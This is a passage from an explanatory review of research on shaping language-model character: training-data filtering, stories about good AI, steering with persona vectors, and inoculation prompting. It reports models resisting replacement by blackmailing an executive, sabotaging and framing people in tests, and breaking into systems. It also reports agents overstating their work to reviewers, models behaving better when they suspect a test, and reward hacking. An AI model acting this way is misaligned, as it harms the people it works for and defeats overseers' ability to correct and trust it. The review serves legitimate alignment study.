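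Further training on harmless material did not undo the effect. The team fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and computer code, and the models' rates stayed roughly the same as after post-training. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, by contrast, training on harmless maths problems had eliminated many of the models' refusals.

The unfiltered model averaged 49 per cent on seven general tests. Adding examples of AI behaving well lowered that average by 2 to 4 points, and filtering lowered it by one point. The largest drops may have little to do with the good behaviour in the examples. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, adding good examples throughout lowered the score from 66 to 55 per cent, but adding bad ones lowered it to 54. The score stayed at 66 when the team added the good examples to the filtered corpus. Differences between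 training runs could explain much of this variation.

### The human liars stayed in

The blocklist removed a page about a deceitful robot but kept one about a deceitful banker, so all four models were trained on about as much human lying and bullying as any other model trained on the web. A base model trained on all of that text, and on stories of rogue AI as well, still chose the good answer 91 per cent of the time when told that it was an AI. The result does not show what would happen if the text about human lying and bullying were removed.

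The human material may explain why the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All became broadly misaligned, and none of the four corpora gave consistent protection. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on text about good AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. If bad advice makes a model act like a human villain, as the work of Vetter and colleagues suggests, then documents about how an AI should behave may not affect that character.

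*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a test of how much the earlier text matters, using an artificial world instead of human language. The tasks in this world had an aligned and a misaligned version, so the researchers could control how much misalignment a small model saw in pretraining. They then trained it to behave well, and finally to misbehave on one narrow task. To measure how far the misbehaviour spread, they compared it on other tasks with misbehaviour on the trained one:

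spread = misbehaviour on other tasks ÷ misbehaviour on the trained task.

More misaligned text in pretraining raised the spread from about 0.20 to about 0.37 when the narrow task was hard, but made little difference when it was easy. A plain lie resembles the easy task and an elaborate fraud the hard one, so filtering might limit the spread of complicated misconduct more than that of simple lying. However, this extrapolates far beyond a result from an artificial world.

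Tice and colleagues also gave their models a personality test of some 8,000 questions, which included the Dark Triad traits. In one question, a person asks whether it is all right to destroy a rival's business as payback. Two of the four possible replies are decent, one suggests spreading rumours and one suggests hacking the rival's computers. The base model trained with good examples scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the one trained on unfiltered data.

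The filtered model scored higher on these traits than the unfiltered one. The team thinks this is because the filtered model had a poor idea of how an AI should behave and was closer to guessing. Two of the four replies to each question are dark, so a model that guesses would pick a dark one half the time. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models. The good examples had little effect on the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure, such as agreeableness, so they seem to have taught something fairly narrow.

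### How close the lessons came to the test

A model that has read thousands of documents about an AI making the right choice in a particular situation has nearly seen the answer to a question about that situation. The textbook questions only partly guard against this, because one model wrote both sets of questions in the same style and both concern AI safety. The good answer usually involves being open with developers and accepting their control, so a model could learn to prefer answers that sound like this without becoming more honest.

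The bad answers were also easy to spot. GPT-5.2, a much more capable OpenAI model, chose them less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful and harmless, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This shows that the questions measure something recognisable, and the rate of bad answers also rose after the fine-tuning on bad advice. But a real agent seldom gets a choice between two sentences, one of which describes hiding its loyalties from its testers. Small models can't do the long tasks in which such a choice would arise naturally, and the team says it measured propensity in a simple form.

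Stories that were less like the questions lowered the rate of bad choices much less than the targeted documents did. The team tried rewriting old novels so that, for instance, Huckleberry Finn had a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, and also tried stories about a virtuous being with a newly invented name. These may have worked less well because most of a novel is plot and scenery, or because small models cannot apply a lesson from such a story to a decision about their own replacement. If fiction about good characters has so little effect, fiction about evil AI may also do less harm than people fear.

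OLMo 2, an openly documented model of about the same size that was not trained on these special documents, chose badly only 8 per cent of the time on the article questions with the helpful-assistant prompt. The best of the four main models did so 9 per cent of the time. OLMo 2 differed in too many ways for a fair comparison, but thorough post-training can apparently achieve about the same score without the special documents.

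### The case for not worrying

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI called Agent-4 secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Some readers told the group that publishing such a scenario could help bring it about. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that pretraining has a minor influence on a model's values. Claude, for example, seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, though most people who wrote its training text care less about the subject.

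The essay also discusses the experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, in which documents describing Claude as a habitual reward hacker made it hack more. The researchers trained the model on these documents after pretraining, which probably made them more prominent than a few pages in a vast corpus would be. Even so, every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour greatly reduced the hacking. AI Futures Project expects post-training to matter more as companies devote more of their computing power to it.

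*Alignment Pretraining* answers part of this argument. It spread its documents through pretraining, and some of their effect survived post-training. Filtering out only text that people had already written also changed the base model's behaviour. But the post-training did not include reinforcement learning, the stage that the AI Futures Project expects to shape future models most.

### Adding reinforcement learning

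OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same hypothesis with reinforcement learning included. Training on documents about well-behaved AI improved the model's behavior in chat tests, especially early in reinforcement learning. It also helped in some tests where the model acted as an agent in situations like those in the documents, but it did not broadly improve behavior across tests of scheming.

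In most settings, documents about badly behaved AI helped as much as documents about good AI. This resembles the odd 21 per cent result and makes that result look less like chance. It is also hard to reconcile with a simple self-fulfilling prophecy, in which training on documents about bad AI should make a model worse. Tice and colleagues' explanation for the 21 per cent may apply here too, and if it does, filtering out the bad examples would remove something useful.

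In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can override what a model has read. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, while others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, the charter models followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit models chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

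The team then changed 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, so that they favoured the opposite motive. The charter models now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit models chose profit only 46 per cent of the time. In conversation, the charter models described and endorsed the charter as before. A model might therefore score well on a two-choice question about what an AI should do, yet behave quite differently at work.

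Baines and colleagues also replaced the examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. When the models did not reason in writing, reading about the charter raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 when they learned from examples. Models that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit anyway. Baines and colleagues note that they reconstructed the method from public sources and that AI companies may use better versions. Their experiment also concerns trade rules, not deceit. But a model can evidently know how an AI like itself is supposed to behave and still follow the small part of its training that favors the opposite behavior.

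### Whether to stop writing about rogue AI

In the discussion of Turner's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, agreed with its claims but asked Turner to warn readers not to stop discussing how AI could go wrong. Turner added a warning under the heading "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", and said that self-censorship would make no difference among trillions of other tokens. The experiments support this, since adding documents about bad AI had only a modest effect even when they filled 1 per cent of a corpus. One more essay should have almost no effect, and a worried developer can leave it out of the training data.

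Leaving out the whole subject could make a model less useful. Another commenter wanted to use slightly superhuman AI to help make far more powerful systems safe, and did not see how it could do that without knowing the ways such systems fail. A model without this knowledge would also be a poor adviser to someone deciding how far to trust an AI agent with a company's accounts. Turner replied that reading about AIs deceiving people might strengthen whatever inside the model produces deception, even if the model would have learned about deception anyway. Turner said the argument was not about keeping AI ignorant of deception.

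Tice and colleagues would still filter some text about AI, such as detailed technical accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. These accounts could help a model work out when someone is watching, and a model can be honest without knowing this.

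## Adding examples of good conduct and the reasons for it

Developers can also leave HAL 9000 and the deceitful banker in the corpus and teach the assistant how to judge them. Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for the cause and the kinds of training that made the behaviour rarer. Blackmail combines a threat with the misuse of a secret, so these tests are closer to human aggression and deceit than tests of rude language are.

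### Why Claude turned to blackmail

The test resembles the one in the emotion study, in which an AI email assistant can threaten to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version of the work, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96 per cent of runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives blackmail rates of 79 to 96 per cent for Gemini, GPT, Grok and DeepSeek models.

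Different companies trained these models, so a common cause seems likely. The companies all use web text, but the models also all faced the same test, which supplied a goal, a threat and a secret, and left few ways to avoid the threat other than blackmail. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of the test was to show policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

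Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such conduct by mistake. Training in other skills, such as coding, might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. They think the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model could reply but not use tools, so it had little practice with situations where it could email a threat.

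When Anthropic ran a small version of its safety training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. The training evidently neither taught blackmail nor removed it. The run concentrated on safety data, so it is weaker evidence about training in other skills. Højmark and colleagues measured growing attention to the grader, so it would be premature to rule out the second explanation.

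In a sabotage test set in cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used a different, randomly chosen name, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and that another name detached it from the character that safety training had shaped. In the emotion study, the model played an assistant called Alex, so the name may have contributed to the blackmail there too.

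### How much to blame science fiction

Even if the model did fall back on pretraining, it is unclear which texts were responsible. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, though they have not demonstrated this. The effect of the name suggests that safety training had attached good conduct to the Claude character, but it doesn't show where the other characters came from.

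Researchers had a base model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. They trained one model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary conversations, and another on the conversations alone. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, although the stories did not target blackmail. So fiction can change how an AI agent acts, but this doesn't establish that fiction caused the misbehavior, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

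Constellationism's blog essay *Rousseau with GPUs* objects that the model had also read history, Shakespeare and the Bible, which contain plenty about what happens when one party is at another's mercy. The objection is fair, since HAL 9000 and Skynet kill people, whereas threatening to expose an affair is a very human crime. The model may have learned the crime from novels about people, and learned from novels about machines that an AI would commit it.

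Researchers could help to separate these sources by replacing the AI in the scenario with a human employee about to lose his job, and having the model write what he does. If the employee blackmailed the executive as often as the AI did, stories about AI would explain little of the behaviour. Pretraining a model without such stories and then giving it the blackmail test would be more direct, but far more expensive.

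Press reports often made the explanation sound more certain than it is. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction, though the same article later called the explanation plausible and possibly incomplete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) was more accurate because it presented the explanation as what Anthropic thinks. Anthropic had encouraged the stronger reading, since both outlets quote it as naming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" as the source. The Next Web also described the remedy as stories in which cornered AIs choose better, but the stories weren't about cornered AIs, and the most efficient remedy wasn't fiction.

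### Refusing, and saying why

Anthropic first tried training on situations much like those in the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. The team kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not take the unethical option and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The results below are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

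| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good conduct alone removed only about a third of the misconduct, even though they closely matched the test. In one example, an AI that assesses damaged boats declines to sabotage a competing system, but most of its response is analysis of the business situation.

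To get better examples, the team gave Claude extra instructions when it wrote its responses, then deleted those instructions before training. The most effective instruction was to be open, oppose deception and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. In one of the resulting responses, an AI faces an unfair comparison with another system and could alter the performance data. It reasons that this would falsify records, and decides to state its objection clearly and use the proper channels. The results were similar to the earlier ones when the team cut every set to 8,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

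The persona account suggests why the reasons might matter. A refusal is compatible with an honest character, but also with a schemer who thinks the plan too risky. In the terms of Bayes' rule,

new odds of honest to schemer = old odds × (chance an honest character gives this answer ÷ chance a schemer gives it).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest character would refuse 95 per cent of the time and the schemer 80 per cent. A bare refusal then multiplies the odds that the character is honest by only about 1.2. If the honest character would also explain the harm to the victim in 60 per cent of cases, and the schemer in 6 per cent, an answer with that explanation multiplies the odds by 10. That factor would be smaller if the schemer were a practised hypocrite who always gave noble reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say only that teaching the principles behind good conduct seems to work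 better than demonstrations alone, and do not make this calculation.

### Advice about a power grid

In the smallest set in the table, the user faces the dilemma, not the AI, and Claude advises. In an example chosen at random, the cybersecurity architect of a regional power grid is tired of waiting for human approval before defending it. The rules require approval for any measure that might affect more than 10 per cent of network capacity, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20 or 25 per cent.

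Claude declines to pick a number. It asks what went wrong in the earlier incident, and suggests automatic action for small, reversible measures and human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt the supply. The answer teaches something about human oversight without mentioning an AI's own survival. Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on the set of similar dilemmas, which was 28 times larger.

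Nearly all of the benefit of training on dilemmas that users faced came from the quality of the answers. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, barely below where it started. When the team kept the rewriting but skipped a step that made the users' questions more realistic, the rate was 2 per cent.

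The advice was also closer to the test than it sounds. The team began by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI willing to take extreme action for its own interests, and asking for relevant principles. Many of the users seeking advice could get what they wanted by breaking norms or evading oversight. Still, the model had to apply what it learned from advising people on their decisions to its own decisions and actions.

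It also did best on a broader automated audit, where training on the similar dilemmas had brought no clear gain. A low rate of misbehaviour on a test is weak evidence of a model's character if the model has practised for that test. This applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose near-zero blackmail rate made it look like an honest fraud investigator. Sonnet 4.5 had practised on dilemmas much like the test, and in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not practised on them.

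### Reading about a good character

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to teach a model the whole constitution. They had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents about it, some neutral or critical. They found that a model learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from conversations with the same information. They guess that a model learns facts mainly from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the Assistant makes things up.

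A large set of these documents, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The starting rate is much higher than the 22 per cent in the table because it covers blackmail alone, in models that had received only generic conversation training after pretraining. Nineteen per cent would be alarming in a finished product, but the documents were only the first part of training.

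A model might recite a constitution without acting on it. The team found that models that recalled the document better also answered open questions about values better and blackmailed less. This is encouraging, although training on more documents would improve both recall and conduct even if better recall did not cause better conduct. Less encouragingly, models answered somewhat differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Opus 4.5. A model can evidently know what Claude is supposed to believe without fully seeing itself as Claude.

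About 12,000 of the stories, some 30 million tokens, showed an AI with good psychological health. The character sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays steady in difficult conversations, and the narrator describes its thoughts and feelings. Many of the conversations were ordinary. Adding these stories to the documents cut blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. This fits the emotion study, in which strengthening "calm" made blackmail rarer. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological skills matter, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have the same effect.

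The main argument for such role models is that they add good examples without removing any of the model's knowledge. An assistant that has read about scams and coercive partners can still recognise them, and the new examples show it what a decent character does with that knowledge. Developers also do not have to decide which novels to delete from the training data. The method can supply examples that ordinary text seldom contains, such as an AI agent that disagrees with its employer and objects openly. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a model can learn to write a calm and honest character without becoming one, and better scores on a blackmail test do not show whether it has become one.

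### What later training left in place

The team tested whether the benefit of the documents would last through reinforcement learning, in which a model trains for rewards. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had trained only on ordinary examples, mostly maths and coding. The other three had trained on the constitution documents, and two of those had also trained on high-quality conversations about avoiding harm or about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning, and the versions that were better beforehand remained better.

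However, the team chose reinforcement-learning tasks that targeted harmlessness, so the later training pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's experiment with stories of good and bad AI used harsher conditions. Its reinforcement learning covered maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, and most of the difference between the two kinds of story disappeared. Clear differences remained on only two conversation tests. One was blackmail, where models trained on the good stories did better. Blackmail may therefore be an unusually favourable test for this method.

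Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it. They say that preventing this also requires rewards consistent with the constitution. If reward is a major source of deceit, as Olson and Christiano argue, this is a large exception. They also worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and can't say how well the methods will work in more capable ones.

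Changing the reinforcement-learning tasks also helped. The team added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to conversations with harmful requests. The requests stayed the same and the model never needed the tools, yet its scores on the three misconduct tests improved faster. This suggests that a model's good conduct can depend on something as superficial as the layout of a conversation.

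### "Often generalizes poorly"

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal activity of models, was less hopeful in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also points to recent misconduct, including the break-ins during security tests.

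The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over to new situations and Lindsey found that much of it doesn't. *Teaching Claude Why* includes examples of failure, such as the 10,000 refusals that hardly helped. It also reports that Anthropic applied the better methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards. Claude Mythos 5 had presumably been trained with these methods before it broke into real systems, so they did not prevent the break-ins.

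The kind of situation may explain much of the difference. In the blackmail test, the wrong act is obvious, and a model that has learned to weigh its values can do so. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and if nobody real could be hurt, there was no dilemma to reason about. Better ethical reasoning can't help much when a model has already dismissed the facts that call for it.

Everyday dishonesty may be a similar case. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose reports convince reviewers that they have succeeded when they haven't, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. An agent that picks its own reviewers sometimes gives them instructions that lead to milder reviews. This behavior resembles an employee padding a progress report more than a film villain, and it could easily come from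 rewarding work that merely looks finished.

There is also hopeful evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark held back from the search, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could measure their progress on public tests, and a developer can't search this way for a fix to a failure that nobody has noticed.

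Low scores may also flatter a model that recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into sentences and found cases in which it believed it was being tested but did not say so. If a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, then

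measured misconduct = share of runs it takes to be real × misconduct in those runs.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, but a model may score well because it behaves better when it suspects a test. If a model suspected nine tests in ten, behaved well in those and misbehaved in 10 per cent of the rest, its measured rate of misbehaviour would be only 1 per cent. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on similar dilemmas. Test recognition is less of a problem in the experiments on Sonnet 4, because its pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. But training on thousands of similar temptations could still have made the model better at recognising such a test. OpenAI raises the same possibility about training on stories about AI.

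Someone can also hold different opinions about current and future models without contradiction. Evan Hubinger, who contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*, posts on LessWrong as evhub. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones.

### Thinking of the wrong act

Anthropic's instructions for writing the constitution documents forbid any example of Claude misbehaving, because a model could learn that this is how it behaves. But the training often presents the wrong act as an option. The similar dilemmas describe an opportunity for sabotage, and many users who ask for advice are considering something they shouldn't do.

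After training on the advice, one model in the blackmail test listed five options. The first was to threaten the executive over his affair. The model rejected this as manipulative and a violation of his privacy. It also rejected telling his superiors, because that would still use private information against him. It decided to accept the shutdown. To reason like this, the model had to know how the blackmail would work.

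The story of Linda and David could end similarly, with David tearing up the lukewarm reference when he sees what he is doing to his friend. A model could then learn how such a reference works, why someone might write one, and why David shouldn't send his. Tice and colleagues used many documents of this kind.

One of Anthropic's variations provides some indirect evidence that including temptation in the examples helps. Training on highly aligned responses reduced misconduct more when the team placed an instruction to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals" before them. The instruction normally makes a model behave worse, so the examples presumably taught it to behave well under pressure. OpenAI likewise suggests that its stories of bad AI may have helped the model identify what to avoid, and that bad examples may be especially useful if the text makes clear that they are bad.

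This could have a drawback. A model that habitually considers options such as blackmail may sometimes talk itself into one, much as the models in Baines and colleagues' study quoted their charter and then chose profit. Most people would be uneasy about a colleague whose first thought on hearing bad news was blackmail, even if the colleague always rejected the idea. A better-formed character might not consider blackmail at all, though it would still need to recognise blackmail by someone else.

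Kutasov and colleagues did not compare stories that include a temptation with otherwise identical stories without one. That experiment would be fairly easy to run, since Claude could write both sets and a small model could train on each. The blackmail test alone would be a poor way to judge whether the model applies the lesson in other situations. A long task in which the agent could quietly overstate its work would be a better test.

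## Steering traits the model has already learned

Developers who can't filter the training data, or don't want to, can change the model's internal activity instead. They leave its knowledge of lukewarm references and blackmail in place and try to reduce only its tendency to use that knowledge. To do this, they have to find that tendency inside the model and change it without disturbing much else.

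### Finding a direction for "evil"

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues turned this search into a routine in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that represents a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The method can start from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, set out the steps, which for evil are as follows:

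1. A language model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait, once under a prompt that tells it to be evil and once under a prompt that tells it not to be.
2. Another model judges the answers, and the researchers discard those that don't fit the prompt.
3. The researchers run the remaining answers through the model they want to steer and average its activity over all the answer tokens, separately for each set and each layer.
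4. They subtract one average from the other:

v = average activity on evil answers − average activity on answers that avoid evil.

Marks and colleagues report that the evil vector breaks down into finer features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. These features are also active on pretraining text that contains examples of them, so the vector seems to partly reflect human vices in the corpus.

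The routine doesn't work for every trait. If a model refuses to play an evil character, for example, there are no evil answers to average. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that researchers could borrow the missing direction from a related model with different fine-tuning.

### A model with two numbers

Real models have thousands of numbers at each layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activity averages (4, 3) on evil answers and (1, −1) on the others. Then v = (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If the activity during a new reply is h = (2, 1), its distance along v is

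(2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.

A developer can monitor the model by taking this reading as it writes, and can steer it by adding or subtracting some of v.

| Change | New activity | Distance along v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Add 0.5v | (3.5, 3) | 4.5 |
| Subtract 0.4v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Subtract v | (−1, −3) | −3 |

Subtracting 0.4v removes the evil part of the activity exactly. But if the first number also represented frankness, the subtraction would cut frankness from 2 to 0.8. Only traits at right angles to v, such as one along (4, −3), would stay the same.

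A developer can also use the reading to help flag training data, by measuring how far the answers in a dataset lie along v and comparing that with the model's own answers to the same questions. If the dataset averages 4 and the model's answers average 1, training on the dataset will probably make the model more evil.

Results from Grant and colleagues suggest that such warnings can fail. They measured which way the start of training would push the model's activity. Evil data pushed it towards evil, as expected, but sycophantic data pushed it very slightly away from sycophancy. The model trained on the sycophantic data still scored 94 out of 100 for sycophancy.

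### Subtracting a trait from a finished model

Steering a finished model is easy to try and often does little damage to its general knowledge. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested several steered models on two tests of general knowledge. Most scores changed by less than 5 points, though one changed by 12.3. The paper also found that steering made models easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safety training. A developer who steers a model away from one bad trait could therefore make it easier for people to get its help with something else harmful.

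Weakening a vice may not produce the matching virtue. A sycophantic adviser fails to object when someone describes a bad plan. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model objected in 16 per cent of the cases where it should have, and steering it against sycophancy raised this only to 20 per cent. The researchers then derived a different direction from the replies of models trained to object constructively. Steering with that direction raised the share to 39 per cent, but needless objections also rose from 1 to 5 per cent.

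*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* suggests using persona vectors as a map of the traits that training has encouraged or resisted, rather than as sliders. In its experiments, two traits that were easy to steer sometimes interfered with each other when combined.

### Adding evil during training

*Persona Vectors* also describes preventative steering. Researchers add the evil vector to a model's activity while they fine-tune it on data that contains evil answers, and they stop adding the vector when training ends.

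Suppose the evil answers are easiest to predict when the activity lies 3 units further along v than it does now. In ordinary fine-tuning, the parameters change until they add those 3 units. If steering adds them instead, the parameters don't need to change. If steering adds 5 units, training changes the parameters to subtract the extra 2. When the researchers remove the vector, the activity lies 2 units further from evil than it did at the start.

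Grant and colleagues found this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Their data is closer to human deceit and aggression than most of the toxicity tests. In one training example, the question is how to help someone become more open to other points of view, and the answer is to make them doubt their own reality and isolate them from other people's views.

A language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evil from 0 to 100. After training on moderately evil data, the unsteered model scored 34.3 and the steered one 1.3. After training on very evil data, they scored 91.7 and 33.3. Stronger steering lowered the 33.3 to 2.8.

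The method can also reduce evil that a model has already learned. The team took a model that earlier training had made moderately evil and trained it further with the vector added, and its evil score fell from 34.3 to 2.1.

To test whether steering also blocks harmless traits, the researchers rewrote the evil training answers in capital letters, a habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. The unprotected model wrote 99.4 per cent of its text in capitals, and the steered model only 50.8 per cent. Stronger steering blocked more of both the evil and the capitals. A developer who wanted to teach a medical skill from flawed data might lose part of the skill in the same way.

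Results also varied between traits and models. Preventative steering lowered the score for making things up from 99.3 to only 86.0. On one Llama model, it left the evil score at 55.8.

The account of units supplied and taken back is also incomplete. When researchers removed all of training's push along the evil vector, without steering, the model still became just as evil, evidently because it had other ways to learn the same behavior.

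### Requesting the bad answer

A developer can also change what a model learns from a bad example by changing the request that comes with it. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training data, then leaves it out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues explain this by comparing training to a school play. A child praised for playing a bully on stage learns to act, even if the lines and the shoving look like real bullying. When a model writes insecure code on request, as in the security course example, it shows only that it follows instructions.

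In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this on harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the finished model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

The researchers then put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples of insecure code. The broad misalignment almost disappeared, though the model still learned to write insecure code. Training on a dataset in which the assistant says it has unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, had also made the model misaligned, for reasons that are not obvious. Adding the same sentence to those examples reduced the misalignment too.

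Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested data closer to human aggression. They trained a model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from a Reddit forum for changing people's minds. Four of the five instructions they tried, such as a request for "a very mean and disrespectful response", made the model less abusive after training. Those four also made it slightly more persuasive, perhaps because the language model used as the judge gave politer replies higher scores.

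Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly change its effect. On a task where the training data praised users for correct sums, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct reduced sycophancy, but changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. In general, instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training were also better at preventing it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where the team could compare the two.

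Grant and colleagues compared inoculation with preventative steering on the same data. When they rotated three inoculation prompts, at a strength that let through about as many capitals as steering did, the evil score after training on the very evil data fell to 31.6, about the same as with steering. A single fixed prompt worked better. For sycophancy, single prompts lowered the score from 94.1 to 5.6 on average, while three rotating prompts lowered it only to 41.1. But inoculation did little for a model that was already very evil. When such a model was trained on more evil data, steering reduced its evil score by 61 points compared with ordinary training, while the three prompts reduced it by less than one point.

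Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that developers can ask for a bad behaviour during training only if they already know about it. Two of their six models also became more willing to misbehave when told to. Inoculation might therefore make an assistant safer for most users but more useful to a malicious one.

### When a prompt brings the trait back

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models can still show the unwanted trait when a prompt repeats or resembles the inoculation instruction. They reused the 90 biographical facts that had led a model to call itself Hitler, and inoculated against them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, most of the new models never or almost never gave Hitler's name, compared with 31 per cent of the time for models without inoculation. With the instruction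 restored, the inoculated models gave it nearly every time. They also gave it quite often when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

Harmless prompts could have the same effect. Models that had learned to write insecure code under the sentence about a malicious, evil assistant gave misaligned answers when a prompt described them as direct and honest. The original model did not give such answers with that prompt.

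The security-course version of the insecure code has a similar weakness, though it had seemed almost harmless. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question came with a note about preparing class materials.

In the experiment closest to deceit, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for obviously incorrect answers. When they later asked it general questions with the same instruction, 21.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, so this kind of inoculation may be somewhat safer there.

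These models seem to have learned partly to behave badly when given a certain kind of prompt. They must have learned something else too, because Grant and colleagues found that random or neutral sentences gave almost no protection, though they would have worked equally well as a cue.

Researchers have tried several fixes. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the method to midtraining and used an invented quarantine marker that no ordinary user would type. Every tested prompt containing the marker still raised misconduct, and prompts that negated it or replaced it with English synonyms often did too. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) argues for omitting the instruction from some training examples. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests further training in which the prompt includes the instruction again, but the model has to answer as it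 would without it. That approach requires a known cue, and a note about class materials would not have been an obvious one.

### Removing a trait or hiding it

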